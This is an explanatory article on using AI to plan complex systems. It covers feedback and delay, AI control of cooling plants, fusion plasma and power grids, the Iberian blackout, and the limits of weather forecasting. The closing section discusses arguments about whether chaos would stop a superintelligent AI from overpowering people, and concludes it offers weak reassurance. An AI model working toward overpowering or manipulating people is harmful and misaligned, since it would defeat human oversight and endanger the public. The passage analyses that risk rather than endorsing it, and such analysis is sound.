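# AI as a planner of complex systems: prospects and risks for managing economies, living systems and the climate

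## What planning a complex system involves

A complex system has many parts that affect one another, so nobody can work out how the whole behaves by studying the parts one at a time. Economies, ecosystems, living cells and the global climate are all examples. People have long tried to manage such systems, mostly with rules of thumb and piecemeal corrections. With artificial intelligence (AI), software could go further by modelling a system in detail and choosing the actions that steer it. Whether that would work, and whether anyone should allow it, depends at least as much on the system as on the software.

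Rush-hour traffic is an everyday example. A longer green light at one bridge clears the queue there but sends the cars sooner to the next junction, where they may block a street that had been clear. Effects can also be out of proportion to their causes. A few extra cars that would make no difference on an empty road can jam one that is nearly full.

Traffic is also high-dimensional, meaning that it takes many numbers to describe its condition at any one moment. A city with 500 junctions and four approaches to each has 2,000 queues. Even if every queue could only be "short" or "long", the city would have 2 to the power of 2,000 possible conditions, a number with 603 digits. Nobody could try out a response to each of them, so any method of managing the traffic has to apply lessons from past conditions to new ones.

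### Measurements, model, levers, objective, authority

A planner is anything that chooses actions for a system in order to reach a goal. Ministries and thermostats are both planners, but the debate about AI concerns planners that are computer programs.

Any planner needs measurements, but usually measures only part of a system's state, which is its full condition at one moment. For example, sensors under the road count cars at some junctions but don't record where the drivers are going. Control theory, the branch of mathematics and engineering that deals with steering systems, has a test for whether the measured part is enough. *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (Liu and Barabási, 2015) defines a system as observable if someone can infer its initial state by watching its outputs over time.

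The planner also needs a model, a representation that predicts how the system will respond to an action. A simulator is a model that someone can run forward step by step. According to Liu and Barabási, an exact model would require a map of which parts affect which, the equations that govern those effects, and the numerical values in the equations. For most complex systems, at least one of these is missing. When they wrote, the available maps of protein interactions in human cells covered less than a fifth of the potential interactions. But they argue that many control problems can be solved without the full details.

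A lever is something the planner can change, such as the timing of a traffic light, a tax rate or a drug dose. A planner can have levers but too few to control the system. Liu and Barabási define a system as controllable if the available inputs can drive it from any starting state to any chosen state in finite time. In one of their examples, which fails this test, a single input drives a hub, and the hub adds to part A at rate a and to part B at rate b. If both parts start from zero, they always stay in the ratio a to b, so no signal sent through the hub can raise A and lower B. A second lever attached directly to either part solves the problem. Similarly, a city planner who can only lengthen every north–south green light at once cannot empty one avenue while holding cars back on the next.

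A system that can be controlled in principle can still take too much effort to control in practice. In the network models that Liu and Barabási review, if a planner has a lever on every part, the worst-case effort grows more slowly than the number of parts. With a single lever, it grows exponentially with the number of parts. With several levers, it grows exponentially with the number of parts per lever, so doubling the levers reduces the exponential factor to its square root. These results come from linear models, in which effects are proportional to causes, and they describe the change of state that takes the most effort. One lever may be enough for a modest goal, such as keeping one average within a range.

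The objective is the measure that the planner has to raise or lower. Somebody has to choose it, because data cannot determine which outcome matters more. For example, the signal timings that minimise the average delay per car differ from those that minimise the longest wait for a pedestrian.

The last element is the authority to act. A program that suggests traffic light timings to an engineer has very little authority, but it has a good deal if it controls the lights directly. Central planning, in which one office rather than market prices determines what an economy produces and who receives it, would need more authority than almost any other scheme.

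### Forecasting is not steering

Skill at forecasting a system does not by itself show that a program is ready to manage it. Past records may be enough to forecast tomorrow's rush hour, for example, because the forecast only has to predict traffic that goes on as usual.

Predicting what an extra ten seconds of green light would do is harder, because engineers lengthen the green where queues are long. Long greens therefore go with long queues in the data, and a program trained only to forecast could predict that a longer green makes the queue worse. To learn the real effect, engineers have to change the length of the green for reasons unrelated to the queue, or build a model of how the light affects the queue that remains accurate when that length changes.

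Steering a system means choosing one action after another so that it reaches a desired state and stays there. This requires some knowledge of how the system responds, but short and rough predictions can be enough. When a one-metre stick is balanced on a palm, for example, a small lean grows nearly threefold every third of a second under the standard equation, which Liu and Barabási work through. A forecast of the stick's position ten seconds ahead is therefore useless. Chaos, the growth of tiny differences in the starting state into large differences later, puts a comparable limit on weather forecasts. People can still keep the stick upright by watching it and moving their hand. Conversely, astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead but have no way to change the Moon's motion.

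### Feedback, and what delay does to it

The hand balancing the stick uses feedback control, which means measuring the result of each action and correcting the next one. *Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2006) gives the example of the governor on James Watt's steam engine. As the engine speeds up, two spinning balls swing outward and a linkage closes the throttle; as it slows, the balls fall back and the throttle opens. Like the governor, the human body needs no forecast to hold blood glucose near 90 milligrams per 100 millilitres, using one hormone to lower it and another to raise it.

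Engineers call such an arrangement a closed loop. In an open loop, the planner computes its actions from the model and never checks the result, so any error in the model carries over into the plan. Cavraro (2024), in *Advocating Feedback Control for Human-Earth System Applications*, criticizes the large models that researchers use to plan cuts in carbon emissions for working this way. For the same scenario of modest growth and low energy use, three such models gave energy mixes with 174, 116 and 84 exajoules of coal, and with 181, 55 and 164 exajoules of oil, so at most one of those plans can be the best.

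Cavraro's remedy is to keep the model and correct it as events unfold. The planner computes a whole sequence of actions, carries out only the first, measures what happened and computes the sequence again. This method, called model predictive control, is standard in engineering but remains a proposal for the planet as a whole. It works only as fast as the system responds. Cavraro expects a climate controller to adjust its actions once every several months to a few years.

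Feedback has its own way of going wrong, and a small calculation shows it. Suppose a planner tries to hold a queue at a target length, and let x be the error, the number of cars above the target. At each step the planner removes a fraction K of the error it has measured. With fresh measurements,

x(t+1) = x(t) − Kx(t) = (1 − K)x(t).

Each step multiplies the error by 1 − K, so the error shrinks for any K between 0 and 2. A K of 1 removes the error in one step. A K of 1.2 overshoots, but each overshoot is a fifth the size of the previous error. The planner can therefore be quite wrong about the strength of its lever and still succeed, but if it is wrong about the direction, K is negative and the error grows at every step.

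Now let the measurements arrive one step late:

x(t+1) = x(t) − Kx(t−1).

The table follows both cases for K = 1.2, starting from a sudden error of 10 when the queue had previously been on target.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error, fresh measurements | 10 | −2 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Error, measurements one step old | 10 | 10 | −2 | −14 | −11.6 | 5.2 | 19.1 | 12.9 | −10.1 | −25.5 |

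At step 2 the late planner has already overshot to −2, but its latest reading is still the 10 from step 1, so it subtracts another 12 and lands at −14. Each correction is sized for an earlier state, and the swings grow as long as the planner continues.

Substituting x(t) = λ^t into the delayed equation gives λ² − λ + K = 0, which determines the exact limit on K. The product of the two roots is K, so when K is above 1/4 and the roots form a complex pair, each has size √K. The error then oscillates, and the oscillation dies away only if K is less than 1. When K is between 0 and 1/4, both roots lie between 0 and 1 and the error fades without oscillating. One step of delay therefore halves the safe range of K, from 0–2 to 0–1. Longer delays require still gentler corrections. *Optimality and Sustainability of Delayed Impulsive Harvesting* (Lawson and Braverman, 2022) quotes a formula that puts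 the upper limit at about 0.62 when the measurements are two steps old and about 0.45 when they are three steps old.

Lawson and Braverman modelled a wild population whose managers set each harvest from an out-of-date count. The delay does not change the largest possible steady yield. But once the count is two or more harvests old, the length of the delay helps determine whether the population stays near the level that supports that yield. From some starting points, the population falls to zero in a finite number of harvests, whereas a model without delay would show a gradual decline. Managers cannot correct this through feedback, because a smaller quota cannot bring back an extinct population.

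### Doubt about a lever argues for a smaller push

Delay is one reason for restraint. In *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy* (1967), the economist William Brainard gave another, which applies even to a single action with perfect measurements.

Suppose the planner has to close a gap g, and each unit of push closes an uncertain amount of it, with mean m and variance s². After a push u the expected squared miss is

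(g − mu)² + s²u².

The first term is the average shortfall. The second is the scatter, which grows with the square of the push because a bigger push multiplies any error in the planner's estimate of the lever's effect. The sum is smallest at u = gm/(m² + s²). For a gap of 10 and a mean effect of 1, the best push is 10 when s = 0, 8 when s = 0.5, and 5 when s = 1. When s = 1, a push of 10 has an expected squared miss of 100, the same as doing nothing, while a push of 5 reduces it to 50.

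Brainard also found that a planner with a single target should generally use every lever it has, whereas under certainty one would be enough. The reason is similar to why investors diversify. If the planner gains a second lever, independent of the first but with the same mean and scatter, the best plan is to push each by 3.3, and the expected squared miss falls from 50 to 33.

This caution matters more when the measurements are also late. Suppose a planner sensibly picks K = 0.8, but the lever turns out to be 50% stronger than estimated. The effective K is then 1.2, and with measurements one step old, the policy produces the growing swings in the table.

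Central bankers took up the idea as a working rule. Alan Blinder, a former vice-chair of the US Federal Reserve, advised policymakers to work out the right response as if there were no uncertainty "and then do less". *The Implications of Uncertainty for Monetary Policy* (1999), a discussion paper from Australia's central bank, records that Blinder thought this extremely wise but admitted that the result is not robust. The result depends on Brainard's assumptions that the planner acts once, knows the mean and variance of the lever's effect, and minds an overshoot exactly as much as a shortfall. *Monetary Policy, Uncertainty, and Communications* (Garga, Herbst and colleagues, 2025) collects cases in which greater uncertainty calls for stronger action. In one, policymakers don't know whether inflation will persist by itself. The further it drifts from target, the longer it may keep missing,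 so an early and forceful response is worth its risks. The same logic would apply to an epidemic or a spreading fire.

Different kinds of uncertainty matter in different ways. *Accounting for Uncertainty and Risks in Monetary Policy* (Bauer, Berge and colleagues, 2025) separates uncertainty about the state of the economy, its structure, and how people form expectations. Brainard's result concerns uncertainty about structure. If the planner knows what effects its actions have and is unsure only of the current state, then in a linear model with squared losses it should respond to its best estimate as strongly as if that estimate were certain.

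A planner can also be wrong about the whole model. Williams (2025), in the speech *Uncertainty and Robust Monetary Policy*, reports that a policy tuned to be the best in one economic model can do badly in others, especially if it exploits a quirk of that model. Williams, who heads the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, prefers a policy that does tolerably in all plausible models, even if it is the best in none. Research on interest rates has generally found such policies, with a small loss in performance. An AI system that searches very hard for the best plan in a single simulator takes the opposite approach to the one Williams prefers.

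### Planners that learn

Many AI planners learn their strategy through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which actions that score well on the objective become more likely. Training can take far more trials than anyone would permit on a real city or patient, so it usually happens in a simulator. A fair test then compares the trained program with a baseline, a simple method it must beat to show its worth. For traffic lights, the baseline might be a fixed timetable.

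Good simulators are often slow, so researchers train emulators, which are fast approximations learned from a simulator's output. An emulator can make millions of trial runs practical, but it reproduces the simulator's mistakes and adds some of its own.

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a model was trained on and those in which it is used. It occurs, for example, when a bridge closes and a traffic-signal controller has been trained only on ordinary weeks. Planning also tends to cause distribution shift, because a successful planner moves the system away from the conditions in the data it was trained on.

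Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. If the objective for timing traffic lights counts only the cars waiting over sensors, timings that push queues into side streets without sensors will score well. This can happen without anyone intending it, but people who supply the figures may also manipulate them.

Reflexivity occurs when people respond to a forecast or rule in a way that changes what it was about. For example, a published warning of a jam on the bridge sends drivers to the tunnel, and the jam forms there instead. A storm, by contrast, follows the same track whether or not anyone predicts it. Reflexivity can also undo Brainard's caution. In a model that the Banque de France describes, firms that expect a timid response to inflation raise their prices further, so the central bank ends up acting as strongly as it would have without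 caution, with inflation further from its target.

### Questions for any planner

These mechanisms suggest what to ask when someone proposes to let AI plan a particular system:

- What does the planner measure, and how old are the measurements when it acts on them?
- Which levers does it have, and are they enough for the goal?
- How did its builders test the model: on past records, in a simulator, against a baseline, or on the real system?
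- How quickly do the effects of an action appear, and can anyone reverse them?
- Do the parts of the system react to the plan, as drivers do and storms do not?
- Who sets the objective, and who can change it after the planner has started work?

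## Cooling plants, fusion plasma and power grids

AI has already directly controlled some large machines, so we can ask the questions above about real cases. Cooling plants and fusion experiments are favourable cases to start with, because engineers built them and know what each control does. Power grids are engineered too, but they have thousands of owners and millions of customers, and AI's role in them is mostly advisory.

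### Cooling data centres and other buildings

Pumps, fans, cooling towers and chillers (large refrigerators for water) carry away the heat from a data centre's computers. In 2016 Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, reported that a program that recommended settings for this equipment had cut the energy used for cooling by 40%. But following the recommendations took the staff a lot of effort, and in 2018 Google let a program change the settings directly.

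*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes an AI program that chooses cooling settings for Google's data centres every five minutes. The program reads thousands of sensors and predicts how combinations of settings would affect energy use and temperature. It discards any combination that breaks the operators' safety limits or whose effects it cannot predict with confidence, then picks the remaining one with the lowest predicted energy use. A separate controller inside the data centre checks the instruction against its own limits. Staff can switch the AI off at any time, and the older rule-based controls then take over. Google also confined the program to a narrow range of settings, so it saved less energy than it could have.

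At launch, the energy needed per unit of cooling was 12% below its historical level, and nine months later it was about 30% below. This before-and-after comparison cannot separate the AI's effect from other changes over the same period, such as repairs or new equipment.

A later trial had a much better baseline. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, tested a similar program on a university campus and on a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The baseline was a rule-based controller from Trane, a building-management company, which engineers had tuned before the trial. The two controllers ran the plant on alternate days for three months. The researchers excluded the two hours after each switch and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. The AI used 9% less energy at one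 site and 13% less at the other. It saved least in hot weather with heavy loads, probably because a controller has few options when equipment is running near full capacity.

The program controlled 12 settings, including water temperatures and flow rates, and compared up to 100,000 combinations of them every five minutes. It had to respect 59 limits on its actions and 24 on their results. The limits on actions were absolute, but keeping within the limits on results depended on predictions, and the program did that about as well as the rule-based controller. Writing the limits down was hard because the building managers had never needed to do it before. Sometimes the limits contradicted one another and left the program with no permitted action.

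The rule-based controller had nearly always used the same settings in the same conditions, so its records contained little information about what other settings would do. A model trained on them predicted energy use well, but its predictions hardly changed when the settings did, which made it useless for choosing settings. The researchers tested the model against relationships that engineers already knew, such as the waste from running too many chillers at low load. They also trained only on days when the AI had been in charge and had varied the settings, discarding about ten times as much data from the rule-based controller.

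Evidence of lasting use is thinner. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts the work with Trane as two live experiments, not a broad, durable rollout. It doesn't count Google's data centres as a confirmed use of reinforcement learning, citing the lack of a public primary source. Luo and colleagues, however, call their own algorithm similar to Google's.

### Holding a plasma in place

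A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine for nuclear fusion research. It contains a plasma, a gas so hot that its electrons have come loose from their atoms. Magnetic coils hold the plasma away from the walls. Conventional control uses separate controllers for quantities such as the plasma's position and current, and engineers must redo much of the design for each new plasma shape.

Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022), in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, replaced these with one neural network. It commanded all 19 control coils of TCV, a Swiss tokamak, 10,000 times a second, using readings from 34 magnetic loops, 38 magnetic probes and the coils themselves.

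The researchers trained the network by reinforcement learning in a simulator and specified its objective, such as a target current and shape for the plasma. Training usually took one to three days with 5,000 copies of the simulator running at once. The simulator solved the equation for the balance between magnetic force and plasma pressure and included the delays and noise of the real sensors.

Two precautions helped the network work outside the simulator. The researchers varied plasma properties that they could not measure directly, so the network had to work across their whole plausible range. They also stopped and penalised any run that entered a region where they knew the simulator was inaccurate. This reduces the danger Williams described for monetary policy, that a plan exploits the quirks of a single model.

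The trained network then ran the real machine without further adjustment. A conventional controller formed the plasma and handed it over after 87 milliseconds. In a basic test lasting about a second, the typical error was 0.62 kiloamperes in a current of up to 150 (the target was 5), and 0.75 centimetres in the plasma's outline (the target was 2), in a vessel about half a metre wide. In a harder test, the network held a plasma stretched so far that any vertical drift would grow nearly threefold in 0.7 milliseconds, enough time for about seven corrections. In another experiment, it kept two separate plasmas in the vessel for the full 200 milliseconds. Degrave and colleagues think that existing methods could probably do this too, but with far more design work, so the main gain they report is flexibility.

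Other laboratories have followed. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) reports that learned controllers on a larger American tokamak reached their targets from the first discharge. *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues, 2026) lists magnetic control by reinforcement learning on TCV, DIII-D and three Chinese machines. Researchers are also using neural networks in other ways to control plasma shape. *Real-time virtual circuits for plasma shape control via neural network emulators* (2026) describes a demonstration on Britain's MAST Upgrade. *An Inverse Grad-Shafranov Neural Network Approach to Tokamak Magnetic Control* (2026) reports precise shaping on TCV but leaves routine operation to future work.

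Adishchev and colleagues have tested their own controller on a longer task, so far only in simulation. It has to enlarge a small plasma that touches the inner wall, detach it from the wall and hold it until 1.2 seconds have passed. The controller succeeded in 58% of 1,024 test scenarios. The success rate was above 70% for target currents below 300 kiloamperes but only 28% for higher currents, where the researchers suspect many targets are infeasible.

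Even here, the researchers had to design the objective carefully, because a controller could score well by leaving the plasma against the wall. They added a large bonus for detaching it. The controller then stretched the plasma well beyond its target shape around the moment of detachment, which the researchers suspect makes the transition smoother.

### Who runs the power grid

The wires of a power grid store almost no energy, so generators have to supply what customers draw at every moment. If they supply too little, the difference comes from the energy of their spinning parts, which slow down, and the grid's frequency falls below its normal value (50 cycles a second in Europe). If it falls too far, equipment disconnects to prevent damage and the shortage gets worse. Simple automatic controls have long handled the fastest corrections, while people in control rooms plan ahead and deal with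 unusual events.

An operator can respond to an overloaded line by switching lines or rearranging connections inside substations, so that the current takes other paths. A network has an enormous number of possible layouts. Learning to Run a Power Network, a series of competitions started by the French grid operator RTE and its partners, tested whether programs could reroute current this way. Each entry had to keep a simulated grid supplied for a set period without a blackout. According to *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (2022), the grid had 20 lines and 5 generators in 2019, and 59 lines and 22 generators in 2020.

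After the first round, *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (2019) concluded that such controllers were feasible but fell well short of the optimum. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Power Network Topology Control* (2023) described the field as still "at its very beginning", with many methods partly tuned to a particular contest. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (2026) borrows from AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games. Success in these contests shows only that a controller works on small, simulated grids. The American grid has about 50 million transformers, according to Hendrik Hamann of Brookhaven National Laboratory, cited in Power Magazine's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*.

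Nearly all the uses of AI on real grids that operators described in 2025 and 2026 were advisory. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, presents machine learning in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) as a source of forecasts and recommendations for its staff. Air Space Intelligence (2026), a software company, announced a similar arrangement with the utility National Grid. PJM, the largest American grid operator, held its first summit on applying AI in October 2026 (Khan, 2026, *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*). *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) reported the same month that utilities use AI to forecast demand and to decide which equipment to maintain first. Most utilities could not reconstruct afterwards what an AI system had read and done, or why, which is one obstacle to wider use.

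AI more often has direct control at the edges of the grid. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* describes AI that adjusts heating and cooling in commercial buildings. In RAND's model of one very cold week in Europe, the AI more than doubled energy reserves and cut average costs by around 10%. A mistake by such a program affects only one building, not a whole country as a control-room mistake could.

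### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, a total blackout in mainland Spain and Portugal affected more than 50 million people. A panel of 49 experts investigated it under ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators. The times below come from ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), Gouverneur (2025) in *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025*, and Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*.

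| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03–12:22 | Power flows swing back and forth in two episodes. Operators calm them by reconnecting lines and reducing exports, which raises the voltage |
| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts to climb at many points in Spain |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, taking 355 megawatts of generation with it |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect (727 megawatts) |
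| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect (928 megawatts) |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe, and automatic systems cut off customers |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France stops delivering power, and the system collapses |

The collapse took 27 seconds from the first large disconnection. High voltage caused it. Voltage depends on reactive power, which is energy that flows back and forth in an alternating-current grid without doing useful work. Voltage rises where equipment produces more reactive power than other equipment absorbs. Spanish rules required wind and solar plants to absorb reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. When a plant disconnected, its absorption stopped too, the voltage rose further, and more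 plants disconnected. This feedback acted in the wrong direction, as it does for the planner with a negative K in the earlier calculation.

Operators had shunt reactors, coils that lower the voltage by absorbing reactive power, but in Spain staff switched them by hand. About 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected at 12:32, and there was no time to connect the rest. Staff had disconnected some of them only minutes earlier, when the swings briefly lowered the voltage.

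Ordinary automation played a large part, but none of the causes the panel identified involved AI. Protective switches disconnected plants at fixed voltages, and some acted below the level the rules required. According to *Iberian blackout* (Bialek, 2026), malfunctioning controls at a solar plant set off the first swings. The system that automatically cuts off customers worked as designed, but it was designed for falling frequency. Cutting off customers reduced the load on the lines, which raised the voltage again.

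The Spanish operator's planning model also failed. Its calculations always assumed that generators would control voltage as the rules required, but on that day some did not, according to Red Eléctrica's *The SO presents its report* (2025). Red Eléctrica mostly blames those generators and plants that disconnected wrongly. The panel identifies a wider set of causes, including the hand-operated reactors and rules that set no economic penalty for poor voltage control. An AI planner that relied on the same assumption would have made the same mistake. It would also have lacked data on most of the rooftop solar panels that disconnected, because grid operators did not monitor them.

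A faster decision-maker would have helped only if it had fast-acting equipment to control in the right places. Voltage has to be controlled locally, and only ten conventional plants were providing continuous voltage control that day, few of them in the south, where the trouble began. The panel recommended switching shunt reactors automatically and having wind and solar plants respond to voltage, both of which rely on established technology and need no AI.

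### How far this carries over

The cooling and fusion projects had advantages that are rare in systems nobody designed. Sensors measured most of what mattered, and everyone agreed on the objective. The cooling plants had to use less energy, and the fusion plasma had to have a given size and shape. Both projects also had a working conventional controller to fall back on.

The tokamak's physics was also well understood, and researchers could check its simulator against experiments. Luo and colleagues had no accurate simulator, but they could experiment on the plant itself. They got about 300 readings a day, and the effects of most settings showed up within minutes. A government that receives economic figures every three months would wait 75 years for 300 readings, and it could not switch between two tax systems daily.

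Even one building needed 83 limits, and engineers kept revising them after the AI took control. A list for a whole economy would be far longer, and people would disagree about what belongs on it. An incomplete list would also weaken any formal proof that a plan is safe, because a proof covers only the limits someone has written down.

The grid lies in between. People designed every part of it, but the parts belong to different owners who react to one another, sometimes in ways that no model includes. RAND researchers ran thousands of simulations in which more and more of a grid's operators used AI. The whole grid's performance began to decline because operators without AI struggled to respond to the unexpected moves of those who had it. An economy has many more participants, and they are freer to change what they do.

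## Weather: how far ahead any planner can see

Weather is hard to plan around because it is chaotic. Small errors in the measured state of the atmosphere grow until they spoil the forecast, even though physicists understand its basic laws well and it does not react to anyone's plans, as the owners and customers of a power grid do.

### How errors grow

While an error in a chaotic system is small, it grows roughly exponentially. If it starts at e₀, its size after a time t is

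e(t) = e₀·exp(λt),

where λ is the growth rate. A forecast stays useful until the error reaches some size E, so it lasts for a time

T = (1/λ)·ln(E/e₀).

Making measurements ten times more accurate divides the initial error e₀ by 10, which extends the forecast horizon T by ln(10)/λ, or about 2.3/λ, where λ is the rate at which errors grow. The gain is the same however accurate the measurements already were. If errors double every day, each tenfold improvement adds 3.3 days, and forecasting 30 days further ahead would require measurements about a billion times more accurate.

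Heninger (2023), writing for the research group AI Impacts, analyses an idealised pinball table. Three round discs of radius R = 2 cm stand L = 5 cm apart, and the player tries to keep the ball bouncing between them. Nothing slows the ball, and it bounces off each disc as light does off a mirror.

Suppose the ball is heading for a point a distance b to one side of a disc's centre, and the player's aim is uncertain by a small amount db. The ball hits the disc at an angle θ, where b = R sin θ, so the angle is uncertain by dθ = db/(R cos θ). The bounce doubles this, and two paths that arrived db apart leave at an angle of 2dθ to each other. When they reach the next disc, the distance between them is at least

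2L·dθ = 2L·db/(R cos θ) ≥ (2L/R)·db = 5db.

The error therefore grows at least fivefold with every bounce. The table shows when it exceeds the radius of a disc, at which point a ball aimed at the disc's centre could miss it.

| Error in the initial aim | Bounces until the error exceeds 2 cm |
|---|---|
| 1 millimetre | 2 |
| 1 micrometre | 7 |
| 1 nanometre | 11 |
| 0.1 nanometres (about one atom) | 12 |

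A player who aims ten million times more precisely gains ten bounces. Quantum mechanics rules out going much further, because fixing the ball's position more exactly makes its velocity less certain.

Measurement errors may limit prediction more severely in weather than in pinball. Errors in small, short-lived features of the atmosphere grow faster than errors in large ones, and then spread to the larger scales. Each tenfold improvement in measurement may therefore extend the forecast by less than the one before. If the first added 3.3 days and each later one added half as much as the last, even perfect measurements could add at most 6.6 days. Some meteorologists call such a hard limit the "real" butterfly effect, to distinguish it from the ordinary exponential growth of errors.

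### Forecasts learned from past weather

Conventional forecasting programs solve the equations of physics on a grid that covers the globe. AI weather models learn from about 40 years of reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. Given the state of the atmosphere at one moment, the network learns to predict its state 6 to 24 hours later. For longer forecasts, it uses each prediction as the input for the next. GraphCast, from Google DeepMind, predicts six hours at a time, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 steps.

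AI weather models now beat the best physics-based models on many common accuracy measures and need far less computing, according to *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026). Leading forecasting centres, including the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, are bringing them into regular use.

AI weather models do worse on extremes that go beyond anything in their training data. Hassanzadeh and colleagues list the failure to forecast such events among the models' known weaknesses, and cite a comparison by Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) in which physics-based models did better on record-breaking extremes. An AI model can still sometimes forecast an event that is new to one region because it has learned from similar events elsewhere, a possibility that researchers have studied using Dubai's unprecedented rainfall of 2024. An event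 with no precedent anywhere is a harder case of distribution shift, and may be the kind a planner most needs to be warned about.

### Testing the two-week limit

Meteorologists have long put the limit of detailed forecasting at about two weeks. The figure dates from 1966, when an early computer model of the atmosphere showed errors doubling every five days. Later experiments with better models raised it only slightly, to about 15 to 17 days outside the tropics.

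In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) used GraphCast to challenge this limit. They ran a forecast from the reanalysis for a date in 2020 and compared it with the weather that followed. Because GraphCast is a neural network, they could calculate how each number in the starting state had contributed to the error. They adjusted the starting state slightly to reduce the error, then repeated the process many times over longer and longer periods.

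Adjusting the starting state of each forecast cut the squared error at ten days by 86% on average across 732 starting times, and by at least 77% in every case. For 61 of these, the starting state was adjusted to fit 32 days of weather, and forecasts stayed useful by a standard measure for 27.5 days. The changes were about as large as the usual errors in estimates of the atmosphere's state. The starting state also had limited room to store the answer, since it contained only about 1.6% as many numbers as the 32 days of weather it had to reproduce.

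But the researchers could make these adjustments only because they already knew how the weather had turned out. The experiment tests whether a good enough starting state exists, but it doesn't provide a way to find one in time for a real forecast.

Much of the adjustment apparently compensated for GraphCast's own faults. When the researchers fed the same adjusted starting states to Pangu-Weather, an AI model with a different design, the error fell by at most 21%, at day four. GraphCast's error had fallen by 62% at that point.

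A follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026), strengthened that doubt. It left the starting state alone and adjusted GraphCast itself, separately for each of 36 dates. This cut the error over ten days by 76%, compared with 79% for adjusting the starting state. Even changes governed by just 1,536 numbers, in a network with 36.7 million, cut the error at day ten by 71%. If adjusting either the state or the model gives nearly the same improvement, we can't tell from the improvement which of them was wrong.

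Vonich and Hakim then accepted a change to the starting state only if it improved the forecasts of both models. The benefit to Pangu-Weather rose from 14% to 21%, while the benefit to GraphCast from the starting state alone fell from 79% to 31%. They now say they are less certain that their 30-day result is evidence of a longer natural limit. Some of it may be overfitting, in which the adjustments match particular past weather but capture nothing general. Two weeks therefore remains a reasonable figure for detailed forecasts made in real time.

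### The missing butterfly effect

The result is also hard to interpret because small disturbances grow differently in AI weather models than in physics-based ones. In a physics-based model, the smallest disturbances grow by orders of magnitude within a day or two. The AI models that researchers have tested in the usual way are still chaotic, but disturbances in them grow at the same steady rate whatever their size.

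Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace this to the training data, which leave out small, fast features of the atmosphere. They tested the idea on a set of equations with 8 slow variables, which represent large weather patterns, and 256 fast ones. Networks trained on only the slow variables, at every tenth time step, forecast them well but showed no butterfly effect. Networks trained on every variable at every step did show rapid error growth, but their forecasts were about seven times less accurate.

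Pangu-Weather, which has separately trained versions with different time steps, shows a similar trade-off. The version with 24-hour steps gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days but lacked the butterfly effect. The version with one-hour steps showed something like the effect, but its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days. This comparison is harder to interpret because the hourly version feeds its output back in as input 24 times as often, so its errors have more chances to accumulate.

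Another test was to train a network to run the weather backwards. Physics-based models fail at this almost at once, because friction and mixing erase information about the past, and reversing them magnifies every error. But the network gave useful results for 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future. Hassanzadeh and colleagues conclude that the AI models learn a smoother system than the real atmosphere, one that includes the average effect of small features on large ones but not the errors those features would add.

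Vonich and Hakim suggest instead that small-scale errors in the real atmosphere may affect large patterns only weakly, because their adjusted forecasts followed the real weather rather than another run of the same model. If so, the model's lack of a butterfly effect would be less of a fault. Their later doubts about overfitting weaken this argument but do not refute it.

### Whether chaos limits a superintelligence

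The pinball calculation is part of a wider argument about AI that Heninger and Johnson (2023) make in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*. They consider a machine with unlimited reasoning ability that still has to obey the laws of physics. It could not measure anything with perfect precision, and heat and quantum effects would disturb any system at the smallest scales. Chaos would magnify these disturbances until they swamped its predictions. They argue that because plans depend on predictions, extra intelligence brings diminishing returns in chaotic systems.

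Heninger and Johnson accept that an AI could often predict averages and probabilities even where it could not predict particular events. For example, it might know how often a river floods without knowing the dates of next year's floods. But some systems change their typical behaviour unpredictably, and then even the averages are uncertain. Heninger and Johnson also suggest that chaos in the human brain might make people harder to manipulate.

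Critics accept the mathematics but dispute how much it limits planners. Pinball is a counterexample, as Heninger partly concedes. Professional players catch the ball on a flipper and send it up ramps where its path is predictable, so they score highly without forecasting 12 bounces between the discs. A planner can likewise choose plans that don't depend on the unpredictable parts of a system. For example, a city can build bigger drains without knowing when the next cloudburst will come.

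A planner can also correct its course before errors grow, as the network that controlled the Swiss tokamak did. To do this, it must keep monitoring the system and have controls that act quickly enough. Feedback helps much less if the planner can act only once or rarely.

The argument that chaos limits prediction is even weaker as reassurance about dangerous AI. Chaos limits people too, yet they still make vaccines, weapons and long-term plans. To overpower people, an AI system would only have to plan better than they do, and many ways of doing harm don't require a long-range forecast of a chaotic system. Chaos does limit particular forecasts, but we can infer little from that about how much an intelligent machine could achieve overall.

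### Steering with small pushes

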